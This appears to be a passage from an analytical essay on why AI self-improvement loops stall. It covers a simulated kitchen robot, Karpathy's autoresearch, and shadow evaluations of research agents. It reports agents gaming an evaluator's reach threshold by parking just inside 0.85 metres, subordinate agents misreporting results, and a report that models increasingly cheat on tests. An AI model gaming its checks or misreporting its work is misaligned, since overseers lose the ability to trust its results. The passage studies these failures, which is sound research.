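In these coding experiments, running a set of tests gives a fairly clear result. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a loop with much less reliable tests, in which OpenAI's models tried to improve the software of a simulated kitchen robot. The models could write the robot's task programs and its skills, such as finding or gripping an object, and could install other models for vision and planning. People could not write the programs or skills, but only people could change the evaluators, the acceptance tests and the system's memory. The main task, which took about fifteen steps, was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

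The loop ran for 123 rounds, in which the agents attempted 847 changes and 57 passed the tests. The robot failed all 486 attempts at the fridge task and all 256 attempts at a simpler task with a cabinet. It put an object in the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those 14 an earlier step had failed, and the object sometimes fell in by chance.

The agents could identify an ability the robot lacked when the evaluator described the failure correctly. At first the robot could not see the mustard and mayonnaise, and the agents tried to improve how it ranked the objects it could see. After people fixed the evaluator to report that the target was out of view, the agents requested a planning model, repaired a bug in it and wrote a skill for looking around. Failures caused by out-of-view targets soon stopped.

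The agents never solved the problem of the top shelf. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not identify the top one. The agents tried to make up for this with geometric rules, until the skill was 3,056 lines long and had 33 adjustable thresholds, but the rules worked from only some viewpoints. Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary model that handles both images and language, identified the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents kept asking for repairs to the old model and turned to this type only after a person suggested it. They then installed several such models where the robot's code never called them.

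Faulty judgement also wasted much of the agents' work. An evaluator counted an object as within reach if it was less than 0.85 metres from the base of the arm. The agents learned to park the robot just inside that distance, often where the arm could not grip the object. For 25 rounds, the tests on new scenes let through changes that had made no difference there, and 22 changes passed this way. Wang repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had given different results, and 16 of the differences did not reappear. The memory also wrongly recorded 88 proposals containing requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had acted on the requests.

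The more steps a task has, the less an improvement to one step helps and the harder it is to detect. If each of fifteen steps works 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 3.5% of the time. Improving the tenth step to 90% raises the whole task's success rate only to 4%. Only about 13 attempts in 100 reach the tenth step, so there is little evidence of whether the change helped. The real robot failed at the first step in 57% of its later attempts at the fridge task. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which comes first. In round 118 the agents found a better way of gripping that also worked on unfamiliar scenes, but the robot completed none of its next 60 attempts at any task.

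People made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests, memory and other surrounding software, about two for every accepted change from the agents. Most of these repairs corrected what the agents were told, remembered or were rewarded for. In this experiment, the part of the system that judged improvements got better only when people worked on it.

Improvement was still possible when the fridge task stalled, since a suitable vision model already existed. Faulty judgement clearly contributed to the stall, and so did restrictions on what the agents could change. But this was a single run without a control group, and the models, tests and tasks all changed during it. Wang accepts that a different agent or more computation might have solved the task.

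Other robotics projects have done better. Wang cites ENPIRE, in which coding agents improved the control of real robots until they almost always succeeded at tasks that needed fine movements. ENPIRE has a separate component that resets the scene and checks the result after each trial, so its agents had more dependable feedback. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) surveyed such work in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* and found that robots had improved their behaviour and in some cases their learning procedures. But none of the physical studies had isolated a gain that came from recursion. Luo, Bai and colleagues also note that when robots collect extra training data without supervision, the gains are often modest, and soon level off or reverse.

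### Agents that do AI research

Karpathy's autoresearch program uses a simpler test, a single score after five minutes of training. In March 2026, Karpathy reported that an agent left to run it for about two days had tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These changes also improved a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

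The agent, the time limit and the scoring method stayed fixed. About one proposal in 35 was useful. At that rate, an acceptance test that passes 80% of good changes can pass only about 2.4% of bad ones if it is to break even. The run lasted two days, which is too short to show whether the agent was running out of improvements.

Much AI research has no such score, because the researcher also has to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's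 data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they dropped these ideas after small, weak tests and wrote papers about negative results. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one.

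A shortage of computation does not explain these two failures. One agent used just over a third of its $3,000 budget and the other about 40%. Both could consult AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these verdicts do not prove the reviewer's judgement was good, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same ones.

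In a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent did run short of money. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly. With more money it might have produced a better paper, or it might have kept trying out ideas.

After the pilot runs in the same project, the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to change the agents' instructions and tools so that the same failures would not recur. It made sweeping changes based on a single result, and none seemed to address the main problems. This was one attempt at one round of improvement, and Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research.

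Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and each had already answered the same question in a different way. Some members of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, and they disclose that this could have influenced the design. It is also unclear how much of AI development needs open-ended research of this kind. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is compatible with these failures, because most of that help went to people who chose the questions themselves.

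Results from stronger models are still few. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026), agents chose their own questions and produced five papers. Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, wrote 20 reviews in all. Gemini judged all five papers good enough for a workshop, a smaller and less selective meeting, and rated them "borderline" or "no" for a main conference. Muse Wonder rejected them for a main conference in every review. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the experiment's design had made the main answer partly predictable.

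This looks like progress since the shadow evaluations, but the two studies are hard to compare because the October agents could choose questions that suited them and no human expert graded their work. AI reviewers may also be too generous. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

Stronger models may also be harder to judge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no significant cheating in the shadow evaluations. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

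### Telling the causes apart

The table compares the evidence for the three possible causes in the experiments that stalled, failed or levelled off.

| Experiment | Too little computation? | No improvements left? | Faulty judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unchecked text | No | No, real data would have helped | Yes, nothing checked the text |
| AlphaZero at chess | Probably in part | No, stronger programs followed | No, the rules decided each game |
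| Hyperagents grading mathematics | Unknown | Possibly, with that model | Unknown |
| Kitchen robot | Unknown | No, a suitable vision model existed | Yes |
| Shadow evaluations with Opus 4.8 | No, over half the budget was left | No, the human authors had got further | Yes |

Faulty judgement was the most common limit, but the choice of experiments may exaggerate its importance. Most of these loops changed code around a frozen model, which takes far less computation than training a new one. A company that had to train a large model in every round could run short of machines long before its tests became unreliable. Freezing the model also makes it hard to tell whether improvements have run out, because better training could still help a lot after better code no longer does.

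The clearest way to identify why progress stopped is to change one thing and see whether it resumes. Two of the studies happened to do this with computation. Wang had the robot's agents reason more before each answer and saw no visible difference. Kirgis and colleagues had run pilots without any reasoning, and found that adding a great deal of it improved the writing and the literature reviews, but the same failures remained. By contrast, when people corrected the robot's evaluator so that it reported objects out of view, the agents solved that problem within about a dozen rounds. Neither study was a controlled comparison, and both added reasoning rather than experiments, so a loop with more machines for trials might still have done better.
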